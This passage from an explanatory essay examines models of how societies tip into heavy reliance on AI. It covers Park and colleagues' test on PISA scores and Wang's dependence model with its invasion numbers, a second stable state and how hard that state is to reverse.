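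Their largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in fifteen countries between 2003 and 2022. They use internet adoption in place of *D*, and their three-parameter model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. But using the internet is not the same as delegating work to AI, and the data end in the year ChatGPT appeared. The average score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points, 17 of them after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

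More importantly, the test leaves out the equation that creates the threshold. Park and colleagues take *D* from the data, so they test only whether scores fall as internet use rises. A society with no tipping point could produce the same pattern.

The model predicts that people who have delegated almost everything will recover much more slowly than those who have kept some practice. The Norwegian colonoscopy study cannot settle whether this is true, because its doctors still guided the camera and searched for polyps themselves. The model would also predict that they kept their skill.

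### A trap that appears early

A society where small amounts of reliance on AI die away can still have a second possible state, in which reliance is heavy. Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* shows this with a model of people who turn to chatbots for advice and comfort, not for work. The model divides people into those who rely on human support, those who use AI casually and those who depend on it. It also tracks relational capital, meaning how much trusted and satisfying human support is available. Reliance on AI erodes relational capital, and contact between people rebuilds it. When relational capital is low, people take up AI faster and dependent users are slower to give it up.

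Whether a few AI users become many depends on the invasion number, the average number of new users that each one brings in. In Wang's main example, a person uses AI casually for an average of 2.07 time units and then has a 69% chance of becoming dependent. Dependence lasts 2 time units on average when human support is strong. Each user therefore spends an average of

2.07 + 0.69 × 2 = 3.45

time units using AI. Users bring in others at a rate of 0.2465 per time unit, so each brings in 0.85 new users. That is less than one, so a small group of users dies out.

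If human support has disappeared, dependence lasts 20 time units instead of 2 and users bring in others more than three times as fast, so the invasion number is 13.4. A population with strong human support therefore recovers from a small increase in AI use, but a large shock can push it into a second stable state. In that state, 48% of people depend on AI, another 26% use it casually, and relational capital is at 29% of its maximum.

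Wang finds that this second state first appears when the invasion number, calculated with strong human support, reaches about 0.69, but small amounts of AI use don't start to grow until the number passes 1. Between these values, people can look safe in every test that uses small disturbances. The rate at which a little AI use dies away is 0.11 per time unit when the second state appears and falls smoothly to 0.05 at an invasion number of 0.85, with no change that marks the second state's arrival. In the image of the ball in a bowl, a second bowl has formed nearby, but rolling the ball slightly up the side of the first bowl doesn't reveal it.

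The same gap makes the change hard to undo. If the invasion number rises above 1 and reliance takes over, reducing it to 0.95 does not bring people back, although keeping it at 0.95 would have prevented reliance from growing out of small beginnings. The models differ in how far conditions must improve:

| | A little reliance starts to grow | A heavily reliant society returns |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Invasion number passes 1 | Invasion number falls below about 0.69 |
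| Park and colleagues | *K* passes 1 | At no value of *K* |

Wang also proves that people return to human support from any starting state if the invasion number would stay below 1 even with relational capital at zero. This condition is much stricter than keeping the number below 1 while human support is strong. For a benefits office, the equivalent would be a way to return to human decisions even when its staff are least able to work without AI, such as an agreement to borrow experienced officials from another council.

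Wang chose the numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not fit them to data, so 0.69 is not an estimate for any real population. Applying the model to work would also mean replacing relational capital with an organisation's ability to manage without AI. Two assumptions would then need evidence: that delegation erodes this ability, and that organisations with less of it delegate more. The studies of doctors and pilots are relevant to the first. Testing the second would require following many offices over time to see whether those that lose experienced staff hand over more of their remaining work and take back less of what they have delegated.
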